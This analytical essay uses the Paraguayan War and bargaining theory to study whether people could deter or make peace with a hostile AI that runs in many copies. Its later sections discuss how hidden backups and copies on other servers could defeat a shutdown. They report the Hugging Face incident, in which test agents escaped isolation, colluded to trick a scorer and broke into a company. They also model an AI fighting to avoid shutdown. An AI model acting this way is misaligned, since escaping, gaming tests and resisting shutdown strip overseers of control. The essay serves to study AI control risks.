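Whigham and Potthast based their post-war figure on an 1870 census that an army officer, Hugo Mendoza, found by accident in the defence ministry's archive. Local officials had reported the population and crops of their districts. With figures for Asunción and the town of Pilar from other sources, the total came to about 116,000. Whigham and Potthast added 25,000 to 50,000 for places that had not reported, which gave 141,000 to 166,000 survivors. In 1990, before they knew of this census, they had thought that even a 50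 per cent loss was almost certainly too high.

A third estimate uses a January 1873 census, reported in a German yearbook, that gave 221,079 inhabitants. Kleinpenning (2002), in *Strong Reservations about "New Insights into the Demographics of the Paraguayan War"*, considers this figure more reliable than the 1870 count because the country was less chaotic by then. With Whigham and Potthast's pre-war figures, it implies that Paraguay lost 43 to 52 per cent of its population.

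The table combines the middle of each range for the population before the war with each figure for the population after it.

| Population before the war | 154,000 left (Whigham and Potthast) | 221,000 left (Kleinpenning) | 277,000 left (Reber) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 305,000 (Reber) | 50% lost | 28% lost | 9% lost |
| 435,000 (Whigham and Potthast) | 65% lost | 49% lost | 36% lost |

If Reber is right about how many people survived, whether Paraguay lost a tenth of its people or more than a third depends on its pre-war population. Her range for household size went up to almost seven people, which would mean 370,000 inhabitants before the war and a much larger loss than she first reported. The number of survivors matters even more, and most of the later debate is about it.

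Reber (2002) objects in *Comment on "The Paraguayan Rosetta Stone"* that the 1870 census has complete returns for only 30 of 95 districts. The missing districts had held most of the population in 1864, and some may have attracted refugees because they saw little fighting. People who remembered wartime recruiters might also have avoided being counted.

In *Refining the Numbers*, Whigham and Potthast (2002) reply that district boundaries kept changing and that many of the supposedly missing places were forest, ranches or temporary camps. Even in the 1880s, three quarters of Paraguayans lived in the small area between Asunción and Villarrica, which the census mostly covers. They also think local officials, who had been told to record crops, could hardly have overlooked the people planting them, who lived close together. But they accept that they should perhaps have corrected for uncounted children,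 as they did for 1846.

The strongest evidence against their figure is how fast the population would have had to recover. To reach 491,000 by 1899, even 166,000 survivors would have had to grow by about 3.8 per cent a year, more than twice the average rate that Whigham and Potthast estimate for the half-century before 1846. Kleinpenning's figure would still require about 3.1 per cent. Returning refugees and immigrants could account for some of this. Whigham and Potthast argue that birth rates must have been unusually high, because there were so many women and an occupying army. They also distrust the 1886 census, because the official in charge raised his own total by 10 per cent and then by 37.5 per cent when Paraguay wanted to attract foreign investors. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't explain the 1899 count.

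Kleinpenning's source has problems too. Keith Johnston, a geographer who travelled in Paraguay soon afterwards, regularly asked district chiefs about the population, and none of them mentioned a census in 1873. Later works, including a column for CEPR, a network of economists, often repeat the 60 per cent figure, but they take it from Whigham and Potthast and add no independent evidence. A loss of about half seems most reasonable, and anything from two fifths to two thirds is possible. Some of the missing people were prisoners or refugees abroad, so fewer died than these percentages suggest.

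### Who died, and how

The two post-war counts give different totals, but both show a shortage of men. In 1870 there were about four women for every man between roughly 12 and 50. In 1873 there were 3.7 women for every man aged 15 or over, or about 0.3 men per woman. The CEPR column compares the 1873 ratio with 0.7 after the First World War and 0.9 after the Second.

Women and girls also died in very large numbers. If half the population was female before the war, women and girls made up about 30 per cent of the people lost by Kleinpenning's figures and 40 per cent by Whigham and Potthast's. Few of them fought, so hunger and disease must have killed most of those who died. López had ordered civilians to leave the south, and smallpox and cholera spread among people already short of food. Disease also killed many soldiers, as it did in most armies of the period. Battle therefore probably caused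 fewer than half of the deaths, though nobody has a reliable count.

*Country of Women?* (Alix-Garcia, Schechter and colleagues, 2022) tests whether the shortage of men after the war explains why Paraguay still has few marriages and many births outside marriage. It compares areas within Paraguay, and places on either side of its borders, over about 150 years. Areas with a greater shortage had more births outside marriage and more households headed by women, even long after the numbers of men and women had evened out.

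### Why nothing stopped it sooner

López began the war with some reason for optimism. He had the largest and best-equipped army in the region, and he expected help from Justo José de Urquiza, a powerful Argentine governor who had told López's representative that he favoured Paraguay. But Urquiza stayed loyal to Mitre. By 1866 López knew that he could not win. Some historians think he proposed talks only to gain time, but Weisiger believes he wanted peace, provided Paraguay kept its independence. By then the allies had also learned at Curupaytí that conquering the country would mean heavy losses. The bargaining theory would predict a settlement at about this point.

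The main obstacle to a settlement was the allied demand that López leave. In 1867 a British diplomat, Gould, drafted terms that would have preserved Paraguay's independence and sent López to Europe, but López refused to go. The settlement might have saved a large part of his people, but he would have lost everything he had. Nobody in Paraguay could overrule him.

López's government controlled the newspapers and punished dissent severely. Officers held soldiers responsible if the men next to them deserted. In 1868 López had several hundred people executed for an alleged conspiracy, including one of his brothers, a former foreign minister, and the bishop of Asunción. Civilians kept the army fed. The Asunción Times' *New Study Shows Crushing Burden Of Paraguayan Civilians In War* reports research by the historian Caballero Campos finding that the state often coerced them.

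Fear probably wasn't the only reason the army never mutinied on a large scale. The allies' secret treaty leaked in 1866, and López's government published it, so Paraguayans could read that their enemies planned to take much of their land. Weisiger thinks the Paraguayans sincerely believed they were fighting for their independence. This belief is hard to separate from the effects of punishment, because anyone who doubted it had good reason to keep quiet.

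Refusal to fight had more effect on the allied side. In 1865 thousands of Urquiza's cavalrymen went home rather than fight Paraguay. Revolts in the Argentine provinces and the defeat at Curupaytí then led Argentina to withdraw most of its army. But Brazil could continue almost alone, and it filled its ranks partly by freeing slaves who were willing to fight. A war can continue after an alliance loses a member this way, as long as another member is strong enough to carry on.

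Supply and terrain slowed the allies without stopping them. Humaitá is less than 30 km from where they crossed into Paraguay, but swamps, fortifications and their own disorganisation kept them from taking it for more than two years. Brazilian ships could supply them by river, so they could wait and try again. The delay probably increased Paraguayan deaths, because hunger and disease had longer to spread.

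Some soldiers, such as those at Uruguaiana, were able to surrender, but only López could surrender for the whole army. In August 1869 the allies helped set up a provisional government in Asunción, but López's remaining soldiers did not take orders from it.

### Why Brazil would not negotiate

López's refusal to leave explains only half of the deadlock, because Brazil did not have to insist that he go. In November 1865 Emperor Pedro II forbade his commanders to meet López or consider any peace offer. He kept to this order after Curupaytí, and even after the fall of Asunción, when Paraguay could hardly threaten anyone.

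Weisiger's explanation starts with a commitment problem. López attacked because he thought Brazil and Argentina could strangle Paraguay once they controlled Uruguay. He was wrong about Brazil, which had no plan to annex his country. The Brazilians could not understand why he had attacked them, so they concluded that he was aggressive by nature and insisted on removing him. Weisiger calls this a dispositional commitment problem, because the distrust comes from the enemy's supposed character rather than from a coming shift in power.

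His main comparison is with Argentina. Its foreign minister told a British diplomat that he hoped Bolivia, Paraguay, Uruguay and Argentina would unite in one confederation. So Argentine leaders understood what López was afraid of, and Mitre was repeatedly willing to negotiate with him. Few Brazilians had heard of López before the war, and their hostility to Paraguay largely disappeared once he and his circle had gone, which suggests they objected to him rather than to the country.

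Weisiger considers several other explanations for Brazil's refusal. Any overconfidence should have ended with the defeat at Curupaytí. Domestic politics doesn't fit well either, because the war strengthened an army that overthrew Pedro in 1889. Fear of Paraguay's future strength makes little sense as a motive after its best forces had surrendered.

A rival explanation is that Argentina was more willing to talk because it was less able to fight. Mitre had revolts at home and a weak hold on the provinces, while Pedro's government could still raise troops. The treaty of 1865 supports this reading, since in it Argentina had also promised to overthrow López, six months before Pedro's order. Weisiger's account better explains why Brazil pursued López for a year after taking his capital, when it could have declared victory. The evidence can't show which explanation is right, because there are only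 two main allies to compare and they differed in several ways.

If Weisiger is right, the most dangerous attacker may be one that attacks because it fears something its victim never intended. If an AI adversary attacked because it wrongly expected people to shut it down, they could reach the same conclusion about it that the Brazilians reached about López.

### Why Paraguay survived as a state

The war ended with López's death because Brazil had got what it was fighting for and his last followers had no one else to lead them. Brazil was by then the main occupying power and could have imposed almost any terms. It signed a separate treaty that gave it the fairly limited territory it claimed, then backed Paraguay against Argentina's larger demands because an independent Paraguay kept Argentina from growing stronger.

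The rivalry that López had relied on before the war therefore returned soon after his death. Reber notes that Brazilian troops left in 1876 and the last Argentine troops in 1878. That November, US President Rutherford B. Hayes, acting as arbitrator, awarded Paraguay a large area west of the Paraguay River that Argentina had claimed.

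## Whether people could impose costs on an AI that runs in many copies

The Paraguayan War ended when Brazilian soldiers killed Paraguay's president, Francisco Solano López. An AI adversary that ran in many copies might have no equivalent of López, because if people deleted one copy, the rest would carry on. To make it stop, people would have to threaten something it could not copy. At present they probably could, since AI systems rely on chips, electricity and repairs that people provide. The threat would be much weaker if the AI had already spread to computers that people could not identify, or could not switch off without seriously harming themselves.

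### What a copy is worth

When a soldier dies, his army loses his training and experience for good. If people delete a copy of an AI, another with the same abilities can replace it as soon as a computer is free to run it. The AI loses only what the deleted copy had learned since its last backup and the time it takes to start another copy.

Computers are harder to replace than copies of an AI. Suppose an AI runs 10,000 copies around the clock and has no spare computers. The table shows what it would lose if people acted against 1,000 of those copies.

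| What people do | Time until the AI recovers | Share of a year's work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the copies but leave their computers running | 1 hour | 0.001% |
| Cut the power to those computers | 1 week | 0.2% |
| Destroy those computers | 1 year | 10% |

Deleting every copy would be far worse for the AI, because nothing would be left to pursue its goals. But if even one backup survived, the AI could be restored and would only have been delayed. If it had hidden backups in 20 places, and people had an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each one, they would have a 12 per cent chance of finding them all.

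How much an AI would mind a delay depends on what it wants. If it were as patient as Thompson expects, it wouldn't much mind losing a year. It would mind much more if people could use that year to change its goals or build a rival, because the AI might then never get what it wanted.

### What deterrence requires

Deterrence means threatening an adversary with a loss large enough that it does better by holding back. Suppose an attack would gain an AI the equivalent of 8 per cent of a year's work, and people threaten to respond by destroying a tenth of its computers, which would take a year to replace. If the AI thinks there is an even chance that they will do it, it expects to lose 5 per cent and attacks. If it is certain they will, it expects to lose 10 per cent and holds back. But if it could replace the computers in three months, it would lose only 2.5 per cent and would attack even if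 certain of the response. People therefore have to threaten something the AI values and cannot quickly replace, and it has to believe them.

A threat to switch off an AI can restrain it only if the AI also expects that holding back will prevent the shutdown. If it expects people to switch it off whatever it does, the threat gives it no reason to hold back.

People can also deter an attack by making it likely to fail, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder called deterrence by denial. This can work even if people don't know exactly what the AI wants, because a failed attack would advance very few goals.

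### Why people have strong leverage now

An AI needs advanced chips, and making them takes many people. Most of the world's most advanced chips come from one company, TSMC, which has more than 80,000 employees and most of its plants in Taiwan. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on these chips. It employs more than 40,000 people and buys parts from thousands of suppliers. A new chip plant usually takes several years to build, so an AI that lost a large share of its chips could not replace them quickly.

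Electricity gives people faster leverage. A large AI data centre can draw hundreds of megawatts, as much as a city. People run the power stations and repair the lines that supply it, and a new large transformer may take two years or more to arrive. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. People could therefore cut them off without going short of power themselves, though they would lose the data centres' services.

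The largest sites are also easy to find. They need high-voltage lines and huge cooling systems, which show up on satellite images, and their owners and the local power company know where they are. Clausewitz's invader had to march across a country to reach its enemy's depots, but the owner of a data centre can usually switch it off from inside.

Chips and other parts also wear out. Meta reported in 2024 that its training of a large model on about 16,000 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware faults. Software handled nearly all of the interruptions with little human help, but it could not replace a broken chip.

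If the AI were openly hostile, the people who do this work would have an easier choice than the German arms workers of 1918 had, because their governments would want them to refuse.

### What could weaken that leverage

If people refused to repair an AI's computers, they would weaken it only slowly. If a tenth of its remaining chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, 59 per cent would still work after five years and 35 per cent after ten. From 2018 to 2020 Microsoft kept more than 800 servers in a sealed container on the seabed off Orkney, and only about 1 per cent failed. These were ordinary servers rather than AI chips, and they ran on electricity from the shore. Still, an AI that had secured its own power might keep running for years without repairs.

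People could lose much of their leverage well before robots can make chips. An AI with a large stock of chips would first need machines to run power stations and cooling systems. It could then spend several years building the rest of the supply chain.

The size of the largest data centres matters less once an AI is trained, because running a copy takes far less computing power than training. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, and that an AI trying to avoid a shutdown could copy itself to any other servers it had access to. The most capable models still need many specialised chips working closely together, so they could not run on an ordinary office computer, but they could run in many more places than they could be trained.

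Many of those places also run services that people need. The same data centre may serve a hospital, a bank and a food distributor, so cutting its power would hurt people as well as the AI. The more of their economy people hand over to AI systems, the more a shutdown would hurt them, and the less an adversary would believe a threat to shut those systems down.

People may also act too late. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warn that containment may not work if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. They found no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response. Without such thresholds, the people who notice a problem may spend the most useful days arguing about whether it justifies an expensive shutdown.

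### Emergency responses to an AI that has spread

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States might do about an AI that had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. Vermeer chose three responses that could in principle have a worldwide effect and that one government might carry out alone at short notice.

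| Response | Why it might fail | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, which send out a pulse that damages electronics | Buildings shield the computers inside them, and nobody can know the effect without trying it | Widespread loss of power and communications, and possibly nuclear war |
| Shutting down the internet | Data can take too many other routes, and a capable AI might find them | Disruption of finance, public safety, traffic control and military systems |
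| Releasing specialised AI tools to take over the AI's computing power or delete it | Nobody has built such tools, and a capable AI might defeat them | The tools might have unintended effects or escape control themselves |

The nuclear option has the worst balance of harm to benefit. Vermeer roughly calculates that it would take about 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land with a strong electromagnetic pulse. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of an attack. Even if those powers did not retaliate, people would have wrecked the power and communications they needed to keep fighting.

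Shutting down the internet would slow an AI's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate, but it would not remove the copies already running. People would have to find and delete those copies without using the internet. Cutting the physical connections would be especially hard because there are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private networks.

Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other measures, though they remain highly speculative. Defenders could run a tool on whole data centres, while a hostile AI might have to gather computing power from machines it had broken into. But a tool under tight human control might be too weak to beat an opponent without such limits. He suggests combining the measures, but concludes that none is likely to be reliable and that preventing such a crisis matters most.

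This conclusion is sensible for the case he studied, but it does not show that people have little leverage now. He assumes that the AI can survive and function without human maintainers, which removes most of the leverage people have today. He also leaves out deterrence, persuasion and local measures such as cutting the power to particular data centres, though he thinks all of these would probably be essential to a wider strategy.

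The three responses would also make poor threats. Vermeer says a nuclear pulse would be worth using only if it harmed the AI's ability to reach its goals more than it harmed people's efforts to survive. An AI could work this out too. It might believe people would black out their own cities to avoid extinction, but it would have good reason to doubt that they would do so over a few seized factories.

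### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has also tested how officials might respond to such an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Each run had different participants, who played senior officials advising the American president. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix ranged from one official among twelve participants in the third run to eleven officials and no analysts in the fourth.

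The scenario opened with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the story, the participants learned that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. They had not communicated with anyone.

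Participants struggled most to work out who had attacked them. They thought the United States should prepare for war, perhaps over Taiwan, if the attacker was China, but get China's help as fast as possible if it was an AI. They could not do both, so a wrong guess could have set the two countries against each other while the AI spread. They found some steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as protecting essential services and isolating data centres that the attacker might have reached.

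They also doubted that the government could shut down the dangerous systems and leave the rest running. Nobody had a list of what to unplug first, and the government would have needed many companies to cooperate, including some abroad. In the second half, every group wanted to strike back at the AI but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

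The participants did not know what the AI wanted, which was the most serious gap for deterrence. An official who thinks a foreign government is about to attack can threaten its army or its leaders' hold on power. The participants had no such known target, and the AI had no way to receive a threat, so they asked for research on how such an AI might think and how to communicate with it.

The exercise shows where experienced people expect to have trouble, but it is weak evidence about how a real crisis would go. Each run lasted two hours, and participants did not prepare. RAND also wrote the AI's rapid spread into the scenario, so when participants said that an effective response might be nearly impossible, they were partly reacting to how far the AI had already spread.

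### The Hugging Face incident

A much smaller incident in July 2026 gave people some experience of stopping real AI agents. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran many copies as agents, each able to use a computer for its task, and intended to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got around the controls and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July.

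*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The inquiry covered only about a week of activity and did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

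These agents wanted to pass a test, so they were not an AI adversary in the sense used here, but their behaviour is some evidence of what copies will give up. Some agents ended their own runs to get information for the group. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that agents often pressed each other to make such sacrifices. This fits the idea that losing a single copy may do the whole very little harm. But every run would have ended with the test anyway, so the agents gave up less than a soldier who volunteers for a dangerous mission.

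The agents also recovered quickly from a larger loss. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the system they had been using as a message board, which wiped their messages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents had a new board by 8 July, the day after the tests restarted.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says AI-assisted monitoring detected the first signs. The company closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. When it announced the attack on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. The same problem had troubled the participants in RAND's exercise.

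Hugging Face's staff used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would normally have taken days. The first models they tried refused to help because the developers' safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one, so the staff had to use a model they could run on their own computers. Hugging Face concluded that defenders now need AI to keep pace with such attacks, but people would then be relying on AI during a conflict with an AI.

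OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the next day the company found evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face. It stopped the tests. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the model family mainly responsible, and had locked away the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

OpenAI could have acted earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs or failed to act on them. On 27 June, for instance, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to the agents but advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. Somani and colleagues worry about this kind of delay.

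Even so, this was an easy case. The models ran on OpenAI's own computers, so the company could shut them down without asking anyone else or affecting its customers' services. According to Greenblatt, the agents also rarely tried to deceive people. OpenAI still took ten days from the alarm of 19 July to shut down the last version. If copies had been running on computers belonging to hundreds of owners in several countries, each owner would have had to find the copies, agree to shut them down and accept the disruption.

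OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Cotra thinks the leading AI agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation going inside an AI company within about six months. The company might then unknowingly supply the operation with chips and electricity. Her forecast is a personal view, and agents that could hide might not want to. But the forecast points to a limit on the argument from human labour, because people can withhold their work only from an adversary they know about.

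### Which costs are credible now

The most credible threats today are to cut the power to a known data centre, to stop supplying chips and repairs, and to lock away weights still under their developer's control. I think an AI would have to take these seriously, because people could carry them out without ruining themselves and the AI could not quickly replace what it lost. Deleting individual copies would achieve much less, and the worldwide measures Vermeer studied would be credible only when people had little left to lose.

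People would probably not lose all of this leverage at once. They could first lose the ability to find the AI, and then the willingness to switch off computers they had come to depend on. The AI's need for human workers in power stations and chip plants should last longer, because replacing them takes machines that can do a very wide range of physical jobs.

| Cost people can impose | What would weaken it | Evidence of the change |
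|---|---|---|
| Shutting down every copy | Hidden copies, or copies outside the developer's control | Shutdown drills that miss copies or take longer each year |
| Cutting power to data centres | Essential services that cannot run without them | Serious harm to the public when a large site fails |
| Refusing to run power stations or do repairs | Robots that can do this work | Sites that run for years with nobody going inside |
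| Withholding new chips | Chip plants and suppliers that need few people | Falling numbers of workers for each chip made |

Companies and governments could collect much of this evidence before any conflict. A developer could hide test copies of a model on its own network and time how long its staff took to find them all. A government could switch off a large data centre for a day, after warning its users, and record which services failed. If hospitals and payment systems kept working, the threat to cut the power would be more believable.

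## Whether people and an AI could reach a settlement that holds

As long as people can cut the power to data centres and an AI adversary can damage cities, both would lose by fighting. The bargaining theory implies that some settlement would be better for each of them than war. They would still have to agree on its terms and trust each other to keep it. Trusting each other looks harder, because an AI's strength may change quickly.

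### The case for compromise

Barnett (2024) recommended the law article *AI Rights for Human Safety* in a piece of the same name, writing that it matched many of his thoughts about governing AI. He works at Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI systems. He expects that an AI whose goals differ from people's would usually rather negotiate than fight, because war would leave both sides worse off than compromise. But if AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution arrives this century, he puts the chance that an AI with the wrong goals directly causes human extinction at around 5 per cent.

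Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from a gloomier position in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the published version of that article. They argue that under present law, people and AIs would probably attack each other even though both would do better in peace. A company would gain by replacing an AI that shared 40 per cent of its goals with one that shared 80 per cent, and the law would back the company because an AI system is its owner's property. The AI could foresee this and would have a reason to resist. The company would also get most of the benefit of a shutdown, while everyone would share the risk that the AI fought back.

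They give the two sides these payoffs:

| | AI attacks | AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People hold back** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it to have other goals. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 each they would get if neither attacked. Axelrod used the same game, the prisoner's dilemma, to model trench warfare, but tit for tat can't keep the peace here because a successful attack permanently disables the loser, leaving no next round in which to retaliate.

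Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation better, including one in which each side would hold back if it were sure the other would. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

### What contracts could change

A treaty in which each side promised not to destroy the other would not help, in their view, because no court could enforce it. If one side broke it, "there would be no one left in the aftermath to sue." Threatening the AI with legal penalties would add little, since it already expects people to switch it off. A legal right not to be switched off would help the AI only by taking something from people, who could not credibly promise to keep respecting it as the AI became more capable.

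Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, which companies already have. People might then give an AI computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce and would leave both sides slightly better off. Over many years the gains could become enormous, and an attack would end them.

A simple extension of their table shows how much trade would have to be worth. Suppose trade raises each side's payoff from peace but leaves the other payoffs unchanged.

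| Value of peace to each side, including trade | Does holding back pay if the other side holds back? | How sure each side must be that the other will |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | No | No amount of confidence is enough |
| 6,000 | Yes | More than 50% |
| 12,000 | Yes | More than 12.5% |

Peace becomes possible only if trade adds more than 2,000 for each side. Even then, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking. But the more trade is worth, the less the two sides need to trust each other.

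The weak point is the assumption that the prize for attacking stays at 5,000. As the economy grew, an AI that could run people's mines and factories on its own would gain more by seizing them. Mohseni's model raises the same worry, because trade in the model protects people only while the AI does much better with their help than alone.

Salib and Goldstein divide AI systems into those people can reliably control, those that could reliably overpower humanity, and a wide middle group for which war would be a real gamble. They limit their argument to the middle group, which they expect to dominate in the short and medium term. The most powerful systems might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them, so contracts would give these systems little reason to hold back. The middle group could still include systems far more capable than people, if human work were still worth buying.

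Another difficulty is that giving an AI computing power under a contract makes it stronger, so people could end up in a weak position after a series of deals, none of which seemed dangerous. Enforcement is also difficult, because a court can make an AI pay damages only if somebody can seize its property. Salib and Goldstein partly answer this by arguing that each side would still know from the law what to expect from the other, even where nobody could strictly enforce it.

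### Disagreement about who would win

Goldstein, writing alone, is more pessimistic. He points out that nobody knows how to turn a test score into a chance of winning a war. Even if an AI answered 90 per cent of the questions in a standard test correctly, we could infer very little about how it would do against an army. There has never been a war of this kind to learn from, and much of the fighting might take place over computer networks. AI systems also behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training, and even their developers can't easily work out how they will pursue a goal.

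Uncertainty alone doesn't cause wars, because two sides can be unsure who would win and still agree on the odds. But people and AIs may draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and Goldstein expects people to be overconfident. Some will see any AI as a tool and put their own chance of winning at 100 per cent. In the earlier example, where war destroyed a fifth of the prize, a deal became impossible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to more than 125 per cent. If people were certain of victory, a deal would be impossible once the AI put its own chance above 25 per cent.

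The more destructive a war would be, the more the two sides can disagree about who would win and still reach a settlement. If both expected to lose half the prize by fighting over it, an even split would give each side as much as it expected to get by winning. Goldstein's argument is therefore strongest when people also expect to lose little in the war, as they would if they thought they could win by switching something off.

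An AI could try to correct people's estimates of its abilities by showing what it can do. But if it broke into a power grid as a demonstration, it would reveal the weakness it had used, and people would fix that weakness. Japan had the same problem in 1904, because showing Russia how it planned to win would have helped Russia prepare.

### Promises that growth would undo

Even if the two sides agreed on their current odds of winning, they would have to expect those odds to change. AI systems improve fairly predictably as developers use more data and computing power, but some abilities appear suddenly. Goldstein adds that AIs may increasingly help design better AIs. People would then be losing ground, which would give them a reason to attack early, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. The AI could foresee this and strike first.

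Goldstein cites work by Fearon suggesting that rational opponents may be able to avoid war by bargaining if power shifts gradually. By Powell's rule, if war would destroy a fifth of what the two sides are fighting over, they would go to war if the declining side's chance of winning fell from 70 to 30 per cent in one step, but not if it fell in four steps of 10 points.

Some of the terms the two sides would most want to negotiate would change the balance of power between them. An AI would enter the next negotiation stronger if it won the right to improve itself, even slightly, and weaker if it accepted an off-switch. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on either issue, for much the same reason that Finland would not give Stalin its islands.

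He treats progress in AI as progress for the adversary, which need not be true. If people had other AI systems on their side that improved at the same rate, the odds might hardly change. But people would have to be right about which systems were on their side.

### Saklakov's condition for peace

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, concludes that peace is stable only if the AI would be strictly worse off fighting. In his model, an AI earns one unit of reward for each period it keeps running. Suppose it values a reward next period at 99 per cent of the same reward now, and people have a 1 per cent chance of shutting it down each period. If it cooperates, it can expect a total of 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50 units.

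If the AI seizes control instead, it gives up the current period's reward and suffers a further one-off loss, but nobody can ever shut it down. The later rewards are worth 0.99/(1 − 0.99), or 99 units. The AI therefore gains by fighting unless the one-off loss is more than about 49 units. A less patient AI has less to gain. If it values each period's reward at 90 per cent of the previous one's and faces a 10 per cent risk of shutdown each period, it will fight only if the one-off loss is below 3.7 units.

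Saklakov then considers how people would respond. If they know that the AI would lose nothing by fighting, they shut it down first, and the AI fights because it expects this. If they know that it would lose by fighting, both sides can leave each other alone. He adds that people might also attack an AI that didn't want to fight, because they couldn't be sure of its motives. Calculating a complex system's incentives exactly may be beyond any practical computer.

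The result depends heavily on the model's assumption that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt meant shutdown, the AI in the first example would need at least a 51 per cent chance of success for fighting to be worthwhile, even if the fighting itself caused no losses.

He also assumes that the chance of people shutting down a cooperative AI is the same in every period. If cooperation lowered that chance from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, cooperating would be worth about 91 units, and a cost of just over 8 would be enough to keep the peace.

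Finally, the theorem assumes that neither side can offer the other anything. People can only trust the AI or shut it down, and the AI can only cooperate or fight. If the AI lost one unit by taking over, people would have to nearly double its reward in each period to make cooperation the better choice. That is a large increase, but an AI that still relied on human workers might well lose half its output by fighting them. The theorem is therefore much more convincing for an AI that is sure to win and wants nothing people can provide.

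### An AI that could leave

In *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, Potapov (2026) uses Saklakov's terms to argue that an AI could escape human control by building its own industry away from Earth. Machines don't need air or farmland, and Mars, for example, has carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and plausibly nuclear fuel. For a long time the project would depend on Earth for precision parts, so a war would do the AI great harm. Later, people would have less power to shut it down, and it would have less reason to fight them.

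Potapov does not quantify this, but Saklakov's formula can be extended to do so. Suppose the 1 per cent risk of shutdown lasts until the AI is independent and then disappears.

| Periods until the AI is independent | Value of cooperating | Cost of fighting needed to keep the peace |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 50 | 49 |
| 100 | 57 | 42 |
| 50 | 68 | 31 |
| 20 | 84 | 15 |

Potapov thinks the project might take from several decades to a century. If each period is a year, the prospect of leaving would make peace much easier to keep if the project took several decades, but would make little difference if it took a century.

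It would also create the problem that Goldstein describes. People would see the AI moving out of reach and might decide to stop it while they still could. Potapov accepts that people may be unable to promise continued cooperation, and that independence would not make an AI benevolent. An AI that always had a use for more resources could come back for Earth's.

### Language models in simulated crises

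These models assume players who calculate well. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how real AI systems behave by having three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) lead rival nuclear powers in a fictional crisis. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, each side predicted what the other would do, announced an intention, and chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

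Tactical nuclear weapons appeared in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached the level of threatening a strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something. The mildest action any model took was to return to its starting position, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices. When one side made a nuclear threat or used a nuclear weapon, the other backed down only 25 per cent of the time.

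All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that the accident rule turned into all-out war.

GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. It lost all four open-ended games against the other models, mostly by holding back while they escalated. With a deadline, it won six of eight, and in some of these games its opponents relied on its reputation for restraint until it attacked. An AI's behaviour in calm conditions may therefore be a poor guide to what it would do if it were about to lose.

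The games are much weaker evidence of whether an AI would make peace in a real conflict. Nobody could die, and the models had no interests of their own at stake. They played leaders whose personalities the instructions described, and in some scenarios they were told that the opportunity might not come again. The scoring rewarded territory and produced a winner every time, so a compromise that benefited both sides could not count as a success for both. The models may also have been imitating the Cold War strategists in their training data.

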